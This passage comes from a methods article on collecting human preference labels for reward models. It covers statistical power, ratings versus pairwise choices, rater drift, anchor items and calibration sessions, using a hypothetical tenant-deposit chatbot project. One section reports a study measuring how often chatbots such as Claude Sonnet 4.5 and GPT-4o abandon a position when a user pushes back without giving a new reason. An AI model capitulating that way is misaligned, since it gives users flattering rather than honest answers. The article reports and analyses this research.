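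The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for a rater whose true weights are 1 and 0.5. These margins hold if the gaps in helpfulness and safety vary independently from pair to pair, each with a standard deviation of one point.

| Comparisons by this rater | Helpfulness weight | Safety weight | Difference between weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.74 | ±0.65 | ±0.90 |
| 100 | ±0.52 | ±0.46 | ±0.64 |
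| 200 | ±0.37 | ±0.33 | ±0.45 |
| 400 | ±0.26 | ±0.23 | ±0.32 |

The true difference between her weights for helpfulness and safety is 0.5, so 100 comparisons aren't enough to establish that she puts helpfulness first. The project would need about 330 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 130 if every pair traded one point of helpfulness against one point of safety, as A and B do. Such pairs can be used to estimate only the difference between the weights, so the project should add some pairs that differ on a single criterion.

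Kelly and colleagues report recommendations of 5 to 25 comparisons per script, but those are for placing a script on a scale, not for describing a judge. Real projects may also need more comparisons than these calculations suggest, because errors in the criterion scores generally pull the estimated weights towards zero, and because the weights are hard to separate if the more helpful responses are usually safer too. A project with fewer comparisons per rater can fit all the raters together in a hierarchical model, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the pool's average. This makes the estimates steadier but can hide a rater with unusual priorities.

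### Whether ratings and choices agree

An early study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate choices for 500 pairs of responses. The two formats gave different results for 59% of the pairs. Most of these mismatches involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other. The formats favored opposite responses in 14% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs in which both produced a winner. Some of the mismatch was ordinary disagreement between people. Even within the choice format, a fourth person's answers agreed with the combined verdict of three others only 63% of the time, with half credit when only one of the two was a tie.

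Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by choosing between responses, the choice-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained model by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the choice-trained model gained 4.3 points and the ratings-trained model 5.0, too close to show that the ratings-trained model was better.

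Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, took 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 data, each with two possible replies. The same 33 graduate students rated the replies separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between them. Two students judged each item.

| Comparison | Same result | Same result, or at least one tie | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
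| Two people's ratings, converted to preferences | 54% | 86% | 0.38 |
| Two people's choices | 59% | 81% | 0.40 |
| One person's ratings and choices | 60% | 88% | 0.50 |

Choosing between two replies didn't clearly make people agree more than rating each one did. Part of the reason is that comparing one person's two ratings also cancels a constant severity. The same student favored one reply when rating and the other when choosing 12% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats measure somewhat different things. That is possible, but the students didn't repeat either format, so some of these reversals may have occurred because people don't always answer the same way twice.

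In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters scored both responses and then immediately chose between them. The strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, though the correlation would probably have been lower if different people had done the two tasks. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still preferred one overall 45.5% of the time, so choices can evidently reflect distinctions too fine for a five-point scale.

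The dataset's high agreement is less informative because Wang and colleagues measured it after filtering out much of the disagreement. They kept the three most similar answers for each pair and removed pairs with widely spread answers or no clear overall preference, and weighted kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Some of the removed answers may have come from raters with different priorities.

Reward models trained on ratings performed about as well as those trained on choices between two responses. On RewardBench, the best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0 and the best trained only on choices scored 92.7. A model trained first on ratings and then on choices scored 93.7, or 94.1 after a further adjustment.

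### When to use each format

Pairwise choices are better than ratings for ranking responses to the same prompt, especially when most responses are good and their ratings would bunch near the top. They also suit a pool of raters who differ in severity but have rated too few of the same items to correct for it. Raters should see the two responses in random order, and the project should record ties and rejections instead of dropping them.

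Ratings are better when a response has to meet a minimum standard, such as when a company is filtering training data or checking legal accuracy. The winner of a comparison may fall below that standard, and scores learned from choices have no fixed pass mark. In Wang and colleagues' best model, the scores ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7 on the benchmark. Ratings can also take less time overall. In one exam study that Kelly and colleagues cite, judges took 33 seconds to compare two scripts and 51 seconds to mark one. At those speeds, marking five scripts takes about four minutes, while comparing all ten possible pairs takes five and a half.

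The deposit project needs both ratings and choices. Tenancy lawyers should rate each answer for accuracy. Tenants should then choose between answers that pass, including pairs in which one answer is more direct and the other more cautious.

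## Detecting drift

An estimate of a rater's severity or priorities applies only to the period it covers. A labeling project may run for months, during which raters get tired, improve, read new instructions and leave. Suppose raters on the deposit project chose the direct response in 62% of comparisons in January and 55% in April. Their preferences may have changed, or the company may have retrained its model in February, so that the cautious responses are now better written. The company can't separate these explanations using ordinary labels, because the raters and the responses may both have changed.

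### Six changes that can look alike

The table shows how six kinds of change would appear if raters judged some old items again, mixed in with new ones.

| What changed | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| One rater grows harsher or more lenient | Her scores on old items move, and other raters' scores don't |
| The whole pool grows harsher or more lenient | Everyone's scores on old items move by a similar amount, while agreement stays the same |
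| Raters weigh criteria differently | Choices change on old pairs that trade one quality against another, but not on pairs where one response is better in every way |
| Raters leave and others replace them | The pool's average on old items moves, but the raters who stayed answer as before |
| The company revises the guidelines | Labels move on the date of the revision, mainly on items that the new clause covers |
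| Standards rise because the outputs improve | Scores on new outputs stay flat, and scores on old outputs fall |

When raters only choose between two responses, changes in their severity do little damage, but changes in how they weigh criteria still matter. For example, if a news story about a dangerous chatbot led a rater to put safety ahead of helpfulness, she would choose safer responses more often, even if her severity stayed the same.

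Turnover among raters can look like a change in their preferences. If half the pool is replaced, and the remaining raters still choose the direct response 62% of the time while the new raters choose it 48% of the time, the overall share falls to 55% even though no individual rater's preferences have changed. Replacing one version of an AI rater with another can have the same effect.

As a model improves, raters see fewer poor responses, and an answer that earned a 4 in January may earn a 3 in April because the answers around it are better. Average scores then hardly move, and a manager may wrongly conclude that the model has stopped improving. To check whether raters are reacting to the better answers or have become harsher overall, the company can show the same old responses to some raters among mostly weak answers and to others among mostly strong ones.

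### Why a shared shift needs anchor items

An anchor item is one that raters judge again at intervals, with the prompt and responses unchanged. Anchors are essential if all the raters may have drifted in the same direction. An analyst can add a time term to the many-facet Rasch model, subtracted alongside rater severity, to represent how much harsher the whole pool is in a given month. But if raters judge each response in only one month, the model can't separate that term from the quality of the month's responses. Keeping the same raters from month to month doesn't help, because they may all have changed. If raters judge some responses again in a later month, the quality of those responses is the same, so any systematic change in their scores must come from the raters or their working conditions.

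For example, raters might pass 60% of new responses in January and 70% in April, a rise of 0.44 logits. If their pass rate on the anchors rose from 60% to 65%, or 0.21 logits, roughly half of the apparent improvement comes from more lenient raters. This calculation assumes the responses within each set are of similar quality.

Testing organizations face the same problem when they compare one year's students with the next year's. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* examines a state reading and writing assessment with samples of about 1,200 students in one year and 2,000 in the next. The raters may have changed between years, so using the same writing task in both isn't enough to link the scores. The researchers used a second scoring of the first year's papers to adjust for rater differences before putting both years on one scale.

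When raters relabel earlier items to check for drift, they shouldn't know which items are repeats. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two researchers label 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers, mainly as annoying or legitimate. In each of two batches, 40 early items appeared again later under new identifiers. One researcher gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats and the other to 67, and few of the changes were to or from "annoying."

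Yet the second researcher found 5.6% of the uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, a difference of about two standard errors. The repeated items couldn't have revealed a shift between batches, because each was repeated within its own batch. An anchor measures drift only over the interval between its appearances. To detect a change from January to April, a company has to give its raters January's items again in April.

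The anchors also have to involve the judgment that might change. If both responses in every anchor pair are equally cautious, raters could start caring far more about caution without changing a single answer. Each decision in a task also needs its own check. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's function, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently in every myth. One person can't show how common this is, but checking only the divisions would have missed the change in labeling.

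A company also has to choose who judges the anchors. Having the same raters judge them again shows whether individuals have changed, although a rater who remembers an item may repeat her earlier answer. If whoever is working that month judges them, the results also reflect the effects of turnover. Comparing the two sets of results shows how much of a shift comes from new staff.

### How many anchor comparisons are enough

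Suppose raters compare stored responses from two AI systems, Alder and Birch. They prefer Alder in 62% of anchor comparisons in January and 55% in April. Dividing the difference by its standard error shows whether it is larger than chance would usually produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄) / n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, p̄ is their average and n is the number of comparisons in each month. With 200 independent comparisons a month, the standard error is 4.9 points and z is about 1.4, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. With 800 a month, the standard error is 2.5 points and z is about 2.8.

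If the true shares were 62% and 55%, a project with 200 comparisons a month would get a significant result only about 30% of the time, and one with 800 about 81% of the time. A small check that finds no significant drift is therefore weak evidence that raters have not changed.

These figures apply when the items differ each month. If the same raters judge the same 200 pairs twice, an analyst can use McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that changed. Alder's total falls from 124 to 110, so 14 more answers switched away from Alder than to it. To get z, the analyst divides 14 by the square root of the number of answers that changed in either direction.

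| Answers that changed | Away from Alder | Towards Alder | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 of 200 | 56 | 42 | 1.4 |
| 60 of 200 | 37 | 23 | 1.8 |
| 40 of 200 | 27 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 20 of 200 | 17 | 3 | 3.1 |

If a rater's answers in January did not predict her answers in April, about 98 of the 200 answers would change, and pairing the January and April answers would add nothing. Pairing helps more when raters are more consistent. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' study, two researchers changed 24% and 16% of their labels on repeated items. If raters changed 20% of their answers about Alder and Birch, 200 repeated pairs would be about as informative as 490 new comparisons a month.

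Both calculations are too optimistic if a few people supply all the answers. Suppose 10 raters make 20 comparisons each in January, 10 other raters do the same in April, and answers from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05. The usual correction divides the number of comparisons by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, so each month's 200 comparisons count as about 103 independent ones. This lowers the z from 1.4 to 1.0.

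### Models in which raters change

Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, compares several ways of adding time to the model. The shared time term shows the pool's average change but not which raters changed. Estimating a separate severity for each rater in each period can identify them, but each estimate rests only on what one person rated in, say, one week.

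Uto's own version assumes that a rater's severity in one period is probably close to her severity in the period before. It also estimates how much each rater's severity typically changes between periods, as a measure of her drift. Under the default settings, the expected change is around 0.14, on a scale where the quality of the rated work has a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose a rater's separate weekly estimates are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, each based on a handful of ratings. Uto's model would pull the middle estimate towards the other two. That is sensible if the rater changes gradually, but it could obscure a sudden change, such as one caused by a new guideline. If the company knows when the guideline changed, it can add a term to the model that takes effect on that date.

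Uto's model still needs anchors because it assumes that the quality of the rated work follows the same distribution throughout the rating period. That is reasonable for exam essays handed out at random over a week, but a company retrains its language model between batches to make later responses better. Without anchors, most of that improvement would appear in the estimates from Uto's model as raters becoming more lenient.

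The dynamic Rasch model that Mignemi and colleagues published in October 2026 deals with changes within a session. It lets the previous item influence a rater's severity, as when a good essay looks mediocre after an excellent one. It also lets the rater pool's discrimination, or how sharply raters separate good items from bad ones, change as the session goes on. The model has no term for a rater who grows steadily harsher, so it complements Uto's model.

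Mignemi and colleagues applied it to 100 people who each smelled 10 odors and rated them on scales such as pleasantness and familiarity. Average discrimination rose from 0.86 at the first odor to about 1.10 at the eighth or ninth, then fell to 1.05. A gap of 2 logits between two odors would therefore count as about 1.7 at the start and 2.2 near the end. There was weaker evidence that one odor influenced the rating of the next. Some raters had large estimated effects, but their margins of error included zero.

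The study varied the order of the odors, which makes it unlikely that the later ones were easier to tell apart. A labeling company would need to shuffle its items and record the order in which each rater saw them. Even then, this model estimates one discrimination trend for all raters, so it can't show which raters are tiring.

### What happened to exam raters

Education researchers have studied drift over periods ranging from days to years. Congdon and McQueen (1997), in *The Stability of Rater Characteristics in Large Scale Assessment Programs*, tracked severity and fit over eight days. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. It found that individual raters' characteristics weren't stable, so they were difficult, though not impossible, to predict from one exam to the next. Past data also became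 less useful as the group's membership changed.

Drift matters to any company that measures rater severity once and keeps correcting for it. In *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009) studied such corrections in the clinical skills exam for American doctors. They found that the corrections could become much less useful over a period of months and, in some cases, counterproductive.

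Correcting for a rater's severity can do harm if her severity later changes, even when the original estimate was right. Suppose a rater was 0.6 logits harsher than average in January, and the company raises its estimates of everything she rates by that amount. If she is only 0.2 logits harsher by April, her corrected ratings are 0.4 logits too generous, a larger error than if the company had left them alone. The correction increases the error once she has moved more than halfway back to the average.

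Raters seem to drift towards the mean. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, found this pattern when they estimated the severity of a group of essay raters in five successive periods. Feedback may have caused the change, because the raters' team leaders were receiving feedback on drift at the time and passing it on. Hoskens and Wilson had planned to test this against a control condition, but the comparison failed, and they suspected that team leaders had let the feedback affect both conditions. Their study therefore doesn't establish whether feedback corrects drift.

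A company that sees the same pattern should also rule out regression to the mean. The raters who look harshest in one month look that way partly because their severity estimates were too high by chance, and their next estimates will tend to be closer to average even if the raters haven't changed.

Experienced raters may drift as much as new ones. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found that new raters, experienced raters and team leaders had similar accuracy and similar changes in accuracy over time, though individuals varied significantly. Besides severity, changes in raters' accuracy and in their use of particular scores are worth monitoring. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) used essays from the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature exam to show how an organization can detect these changes.

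The most reassuring results come from Measurement Inc., a company that scores tests. Its *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that mathematics scoring stayed fairly stable between administrations and that scoring of short English answers became slightly more severe. Essay scoring became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on students' scores was less than one point on scales that span 432 to 582 points. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but the figures are plausible for a program that monitors its scoring closely. The essay results are another reason to track each criterion separately.

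### What AI developers have reported

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI checked for "labeler drift" in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Most batches included comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and reference summaries written by people. The researchers tracked how often raters preferred one to the other and found that the share stayed "relatively constant, within noise."

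This suggests that raters' standards didn't change dramatically, but it doesn't rule out a moderate shift. Stiennon and colleagues report no shares, sample sizes or margins of error for the check. If each batch contained 200 such comparisons, a seven-point shift would usually have looked like noise.

The baseline model also seems to have changed during the project. The published training data contain comparisons between human summaries and four successive baselines: 5,404 for the first, 12,779 for the second, 438 for the third and 1,335 for the fourth. The counts for the earlier baselines don't grow after a later one appears. Unless the researchers kept the drift checks out of the training data, no single comparison ran through the whole project, and a change of baseline could have hidden a change in the raters or been mistaken for one.

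Chatbot companies have published almost no data on drift in their preference labels. Outsiders can't easily study drift with public preference datasets, which often include the time of each label but don't reliably identify the rater. Without rater identities, a researcher can see that labels changed but can't tell whether the same raters judged differently or new raters replaced them.

Attention checks can miss a worker whose accuracy is falling, at least in simpler labeling work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which crowdworkers sorted small photographs into ten categories such as cats and trucks. Nine workers passed the attention checks but became more than 10 percentage points less accurate between the first and second halves of their sessions.

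However, these nine are a small share of the roughly 2,500 people who each labeled 200 images for CIFAR-10H, and some of them may not have changed at all. If all the contributors had been steadily 95% accurate, chance alone would have produced one or two falls of that size. If they had all been steadily 90% accurate, it would have produced about 16.

Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared, was 82.7% early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. Fatigue could explain this, but so could readers becoming more willing to flag doubtful scans, which would be a change in standard much like a change in severity. A decline is harder to measure in preference data, because a preference for a warmer reply usually has no correct answer to check it against, as mammograms and photographs do.

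### Could distressing work change what raters prefer?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose another possible cause of drift. Raters who work under sustained stress, or who spend their days reading disturbing material, may come to prefer different responses. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis on preference labels.

Collecting more data would not remove the effect of distress on ratings if distress shifts raters' preferences in the same direction. Suppose raters prefer a warmly reassuring response to a plainer one 50% of the time when rested and 70% of the time when distressed. If 30% of the labels come from distressed raters, the reassuring response is preferred in 56% of comparisons overall. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions would only measure that 56% more precisely, and a reward model would learn to score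 the reassuring response about 0.24 higher. If distress instead shifted different raters in different directions, the effects could cancel.

Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with much less on people who rank chatbot responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who rank responses may carry strain over from safety labeling if they do both tasks, or may find the responses themselves distressing.

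The paper makes five testable predictions and gives the effect size an initial audit should look for, though some of the tests need companies' private data. It mainly predicts that the same rater will choose differently under different conditions, and that raters who share conditions will shift in the same direction. A model trained on their labels might then show a distinctive emotional style, possibly validating a user's feelings early and strongly before giving advice. The paper proposes measuring this style in publicly available models, but says its measures still need validation.

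Such an audit could find the style but not its cause. A company's guidelines might ask for warmth, or raters might like it even when rested. To test the cause, a company whose raters already do both kinds of work could randomly assign half of them to start their shift with distressing safety material and half to start with ordinary comparisons. Everyone would judge anchor pairs, each with one reassuring response and one plainer one, at the start of the shift and again before switching tasks. If choices moved towards reassurance only after the distressing material, that would support the hypothesis. If they moved equally in both groups, ordinary fatigue or practice would be a more likely explanation.

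## Running calibration sessions and judging what they change

Companies often respond to severity, drift and low agreement by holding calibration sessions, in which raters judge the same items, compare answers and settle on a shared standard. Whether a session improves the labels depends largely on where that standard comes from.

### A session step by step

Suppose the deposit project invites eight raters to a two-hour session. The moderator has picked 20 pairs of responses, most of which raters disagreed on the month before.

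1. *Independent rating.* Each rater judges every pair alone and writes a sentence explaining each choice. The company should keep these answers, because they are its only record of what the raters thought before the session.
2. *Comparison.* The moderator shows how the votes split, without names. On the scuffed wall, five raters chose the direct response and three chose the cautious one.
3. *Discussion.* Raters on each side give their reasons. One admits that she missed a sentence in the direct response. Another says a lawyer would cost more than the deposit.
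4. *Ruling.* Somebody says which response should win and why. Here the cautious one wins, because of the lawyer rule.
5. *Amended guideline.* The guideline author turns the ruling into a clause or a worked example, so that raters who weren't in the room will follow it too.
6. *Retest.* A few days later, the raters judge new pairs of the same kind, again alone. Using the original 20 would partly test whether they remember the rulings.

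The guideline author openly influences raters at the ruling, but can also influence them earlier. The author may have chosen the pairs, or may sit in on the discussion, where raters have a reason to guess the ruling. It is better to keep the author out of the room until step 4 and to have raters record their choices again just before the ruling. The company then has three answers from each rater on each pair. If five of the eight raters chose the direct response when rating alone, five still chose it after the discussion and only one chose it after the ruling, the label changed because of the author rather than the other raters.

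The moderator should also ask raters why they changed their answers, to distinguish those who noticed a mistake in the response from those who now put caution first because the guideline author does.

Calibration can mean either peer discussion or correction against gold labels. In peer discussion, the group sets the standard, so a confident rater can sway it, and two groups may settle on opposite answers. Raters can also discover problems with the guideline itself. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics*, an article for language teachers, cites a 2012 study by Harsch and Martin in which agreement rose once raters used a scale revised based on their own discussions.

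Calibrating raters against gold labels is quick, gives every group the same standard and needs no meeting, but a rater can learn to predict the expected answer without being persuaded that it is right. Volkov, Chang and colleagues (2017) suggest an online version for raters of a Canadian English test, who would compare their scores with those of expert raters. Applicants for Canadian citizenship use the test's results, so there is a good case for holding every rater to one official standard.

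Many sessions combine the two methods. *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency* (Sundqvist, Sandlund and colleagues, 2020) describes one for Swedish primary school teachers who grade pupils' spoken English. The teachers listened to a recording and graded it alone, then opened an envelope containing the official grades and comments. They discussed their own grades in groups of three or four only after seeing the official ones.

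### What training does to severity and consistency

Much of the evidence comes from language exams. Four studies examined whether training makes raters equally severe and whether it makes each rater more consistent, meaning that she applies a steady standard even if it is a harsh one.

Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, had eight new and eight experienced raters score overlapping sets of essays, 60 in all, before and after training for an English placement exam at UCLA. *Re-training writing raters online* (Knoch and colleagues, 2007) compared online and face-to-face retraining for raters of a university writing test. Sundqvist and colleagues tested 11 teachers in June, trained them in August and tested them again in September, with no untrained group for comparison. *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment* (Huang and Chen, 2022) had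 the strongest design, randomly assigning 93 people with no rating experience to receive individual feedback once, twice or not at all.

| Study | Differences in severity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Cushing Weigle | New and experienced raters moved closer, but significant differences remained | Improved for most raters |
| Knoch and colleagues | Shrank in both groups, perhaps slightly more online | Good before and after; little change |
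| Sundqvist and colleagues | Grew from 0.78 to 1.34 logits (standard deviation) | Intraclass correlation for the overall grade rose from 0.58 to 0.83 |
| Huang and Chen | Smaller with feedback than without | Improved with feedback, more after two rounds than one |

Cushing Weigle concluded that training is better at making raters predictable than at making them give identical scores. The results from Knoch and colleagues suggest the opposite, but their raters were already consistent, which left little to improve. Huang and Chen's experiment suggests that individual feedback can change both how predictable raters are and how closely their scores match.

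The spread of severity among the Swedish teachers looks wider after training largely because it is measured in logits. When raters separate strong work from weak work more sharply, a given gap in grades corresponds to more logits. All 11 teachers graded the same ten pupils on each test day, so their average scores are directly comparable. The standard deviation of those averages barely changed, from 0.45 of a grade in June to 0.49 in September, so training probably left the overall spread of severity about the same.

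Individual teachers' severity did change, however. One of the harshest in June was among the most lenient in September. Each teacher had received an email comparing her grades with the group's and the official ones, and Sundqvist and colleagues acknowledge that some may have overcorrected. The group went from about 0.4 of a grade below the official standard to 0.2 above it. For the two pupils who appeared on both days, the group's rounded average rose from one grade too low to match the official grade exactly. But the teachers had already received feedback on those recordings and may have remembered it, which is a good reason to retest with new material.

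Raters also differ in how they respond to feedback. According to Sundqvist and colleagues, a 2005 study by Elder and colleagues reported good results from rater training. *Evaluating rater responses to an online training program for L2 writing assessment* (Elder, Barkhuizen and colleagues, 2007) found that raters varied considerably in how receptive they were to the training. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* cites a 2011 paper by Knoch for the advice to give feedback immediately after rating.

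There is less evidence on how long the effects last. In Huang and Chen's experiment, raters who received feedback twice kept their improvement in severity, while those who received it once kept their improvement in consistency, so more feedback did not simply make the effects last longer. Eckes cites several studies in which raters still differed in severity after training, including one by Lumley and McNamara in 1995. Eckes also cites a study in which such differences persisted in groups of raters over three years.

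Eckes also quotes McNamara's advice to train raters to be consistent with themselves, accept that they will differ in severity and correct for the difference statistically. This is sensible for rating scales, provided that the project keeps checking for drift. When raters choose between two responses, a constant severity cancels out, so equalizing it achieves little. Calibration can still make raters read more carefully, and it can change how much weight they give to each criterion. This change in weighting matters most for guideline capture, and severity results don't measure it.

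### When "accuracy" means agreement with experts

Research on job appraisal seems to measure whether training makes ratings more accurate, which the exam studies do not. Its best-known training method is frame-of-reference training. A trainer explains what good and poor performance look like on each part of the scale, trainees rate a practice example, and the trainer tells them which score it should have received and why.

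Woehr and Huffcutt's *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994), a meta-analysis, pooled earlier studies to compare frame-of-reference training with three other methods, including warning raters about common errors. It looked at effects on leniency and accuracy, among other outcomes, and found that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) pooled more than four times as many studies and also found this gain in accuracy.

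One of the largest gains from training was in Borman's differential accuracy, which measures how closely a rater's scores rise and fall with the correct ones from one employee to the next. A rater who scored everybody a point too low could still get a perfect score on this measure, so the result fits Cushing Weigle's view that training improves consistency more than it corrects severity.

The "correct" scores in these studies usually come from a few experts who rate the examples and then agree on an answer. Woehr and Huffcutt, quoted by Volkov and colleagues, explain that raters trained to share the experts' standards will give ratings more like the experts'. That is an achievement if the experts are right, as they probably are on matters such as whether a summary invents a fact. But treating it as evidence about quality is nearly circular, because raters are tested against the standard they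 were taught. In the deposit project, the equivalent experts would be the guideline author and colleagues. Higher accuracy by their scores could mean that raters had become better at spotting legal errors or better at recommending lawyers.

Raters can come to agree more without becoming more accurate, even by the experts' standard. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) argued that earlier studies had used weak control groups, which made it too easy for training to look effective. Using a stricter control group, they found that practice with feedback improved accuracy, while the content of the training increased agreement among raters but not their accuracy.

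### Calibration in two AI projects

In earlier work on summaries, raters had rewarded something other than the quality the researchers wanted. For OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues therefore defined a good summary as one they judged to be good, and compared many summaries themselves before writing instructions.

New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. On some comparisons, the researchers immediately told them which summary they had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, and the researchers could show raters where they had disagreed. The researchers also held office hours, ran a chat room and dismissed the lowest performers. Raters had to write down what they understood from each summary before seeing the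 original post, which helped them notice ambiguities.

Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons between summaries from one baseline model (standard error 2 points), while researchers agreed with one another on 73% (standard error 4 points), so the difference could easily be due to chance. Across all the training data, raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time.

These are good results for a project meant to extend the researchers' judgment, but they don't show how much the training contributed. Stiennon and colleagues report no figure for untrained raters, and dismissing people who disagree raises average agreement without changing how anyone rates. The screening that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT has the same effect. Taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, with no further training. Leaving out the workers who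 agreed least did not help the reward model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found differences in severity among 15 raters from the same project, so the training did not eliminate those differences.

The researchers who wrote the standard agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can evidently bring even them close to unanimity, but their answers on a discussed pair are no longer independent. The 95% figure therefore doesn't show whether they would agree on the next pair or whether readers of the summaries would agree with them.

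A more recent case involves changing the rubric. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, studied whether chatbots give way when a user pushes back without offering a new reason. Three annotators from outside the team classified each change of position as principled, mixed or capitulation. In a pilot of 30 conversations, their agreement on this classification fell below 0.7, the minimum the researchers had set.

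The researchers then tightened the rubric. Annotators had to quote words from the reply to justify the label "principled" and had to choose "capitulation" when the reason for a change was ambiguous. They could also use a new category for mixed cases that leaned towards capitulation. In the main study, kappa on this question was 0.74 for conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.72 for those with GPT-4o.

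The rule about ambiguous cases could raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment. Suppose two annotators find the same 20 conversations ambiguous and guess between "principled" and "capitulation". They will agree on about 10. If the rubric requires "capitulation" in such cases, they will agree on all 20, and each will record 20 capitulations instead of about 10.

Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the new rubric as more conservative "by construction" about calling a change principled. They advise treating the measured rate of principled changes as an upper bound and the rate of capitulation as a lower bound. This seems backwards, because a stricter test for "principled" lowers the first rate and raises the second. For Claude, 18.4% of changes counted as principled and 49.1% as capitulation, and a looser rubric would probably have narrowed that gap.

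They also ask whose idea of a good reason the rubric reflects. A rubric that accepted only peer-reviewed evidence would reject a change of position based on lived experience, while a more permissive one would count it as principled. Any project that tightens a rubric to reach an agreement target should have raters judge some items under both versions, and should report how much the answers changed as well as how much agreement rose.

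### The same rise in agreement, with opposite meanings

Suppose tenants split 60 to 40 in favor of the direct response about the scuffed wall. Two tenants chosen at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The project's raters start with the same split. At a calibration session, the guideline author decides in favor of the cautious response, and afterwards raters choose it 85% of the time. Two raters now agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²).

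Agreement among raters has risen by more than 22 points, and the majority verdict has reversed. A rater's choice matched that of a randomly chosen tenant 52% of the time before the session, but only 43% of the time after it. The effect on a reward model is even larger. The old labels would have led it to score the direct response about 0.4 higher than the cautious one, but the new labels lead it to score the cautious response about 1.7 higher.

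Correcting for chance doesn't reliably expose the problem. Suppose all the project's pairs are like this one, and the responses appear in random order. If an analyst records each choice as "left" or "right", chance agreement is 50%, and kappa rises from 0.04 to 0.49. If the analyst records it as "direct" or "cautious", kappa is zero both times, because raters who picked the cautious response at random 85% of the time would also agree on 74.5% of pairs. Neither version of kappa shows which response tenants want.

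A session that works as intended can produce the same agreement figures. Suppose another tenant asks when the landlord must return the deposit. One response gives the right deadline, and the other reads better but gives the wrong one. Among tenants who know the deadline, 85% prefer the correct response. Only 60% of raters choose it at first, because many don't check the deadline. At the session somebody points out the error, the group learns to check dates, and 85% of raters then choose the correct response.

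| | Scuffed wall | Return deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Response that calibration favors | Cautious | Correct date |
| Tenants who prefer it | 40% | 85% |
| Raters who choose it, before and after | 40%, then 85% | 60%, then 85% |
| Agreement between two raters | 52%, then 74.5% | 52%, then 74.5% |
| Match between a rater and a random tenant | 52%, then 43% | 57%, then 74.5% |

Calibration can also help without raising agreement. Suppose a misreading led 60% of raters to choose a response that only 40% of tenants want. A session that corrected the misreading and reduced the share of raters choosing that response to 40% would leave their agreement at 52%.

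The first case isn't a failure if raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, in Coyne's sense. The deposit project's legal policy team owns the lawyer rule, so its guideline author may decide when to recommend a lawyer. If raters disagree about directness or tone, which the project leaves to tenants, the moderator should record the disagreement without trying to resolve it. The tenants who supply those labels shouldn't attend a calibration session on directness.

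### A trial to tell the two effects apart

A company can find out which effect its sessions have by assigning raters to them at random and comparing the results with users' choices.

1. Recruit 90 new raters. Have all of them read the same guideline and judge 60 pairs alone, to check that the groups start out alike.
2. Divide them at random into 18 groups of five, and randomly assign six groups to each of three kinds of two-hour session. In the first, raters judge 20 pairs and write down their reasons but hear nothing back. In the second, they also compare and discuss their answers. In the third, they do all of this, then hear the guideline author's rulings and receive the amended guideline.
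3. Have the same moderators run all three kinds of session, so that a persuasive moderator doesn't influence only one of them.
4. After the session, have every rater judge 90 new pairs alone, and another 90 two months later.
5. Before seeing any results, have somebody other than the guideline author sort the test pairs into those that turn on a fact and those that turn on a value. Have the author record which response the amended guideline favors in each.
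6. Have a panel of the chatbot's users judge the same test pairs without seeing the guideline, but with any facts they need to tell whether a response is correct.

At two minutes a pair, each rater works for ten hours. At $20 an hour, the raters' wages come to $18,000, not including the cost of the panel.

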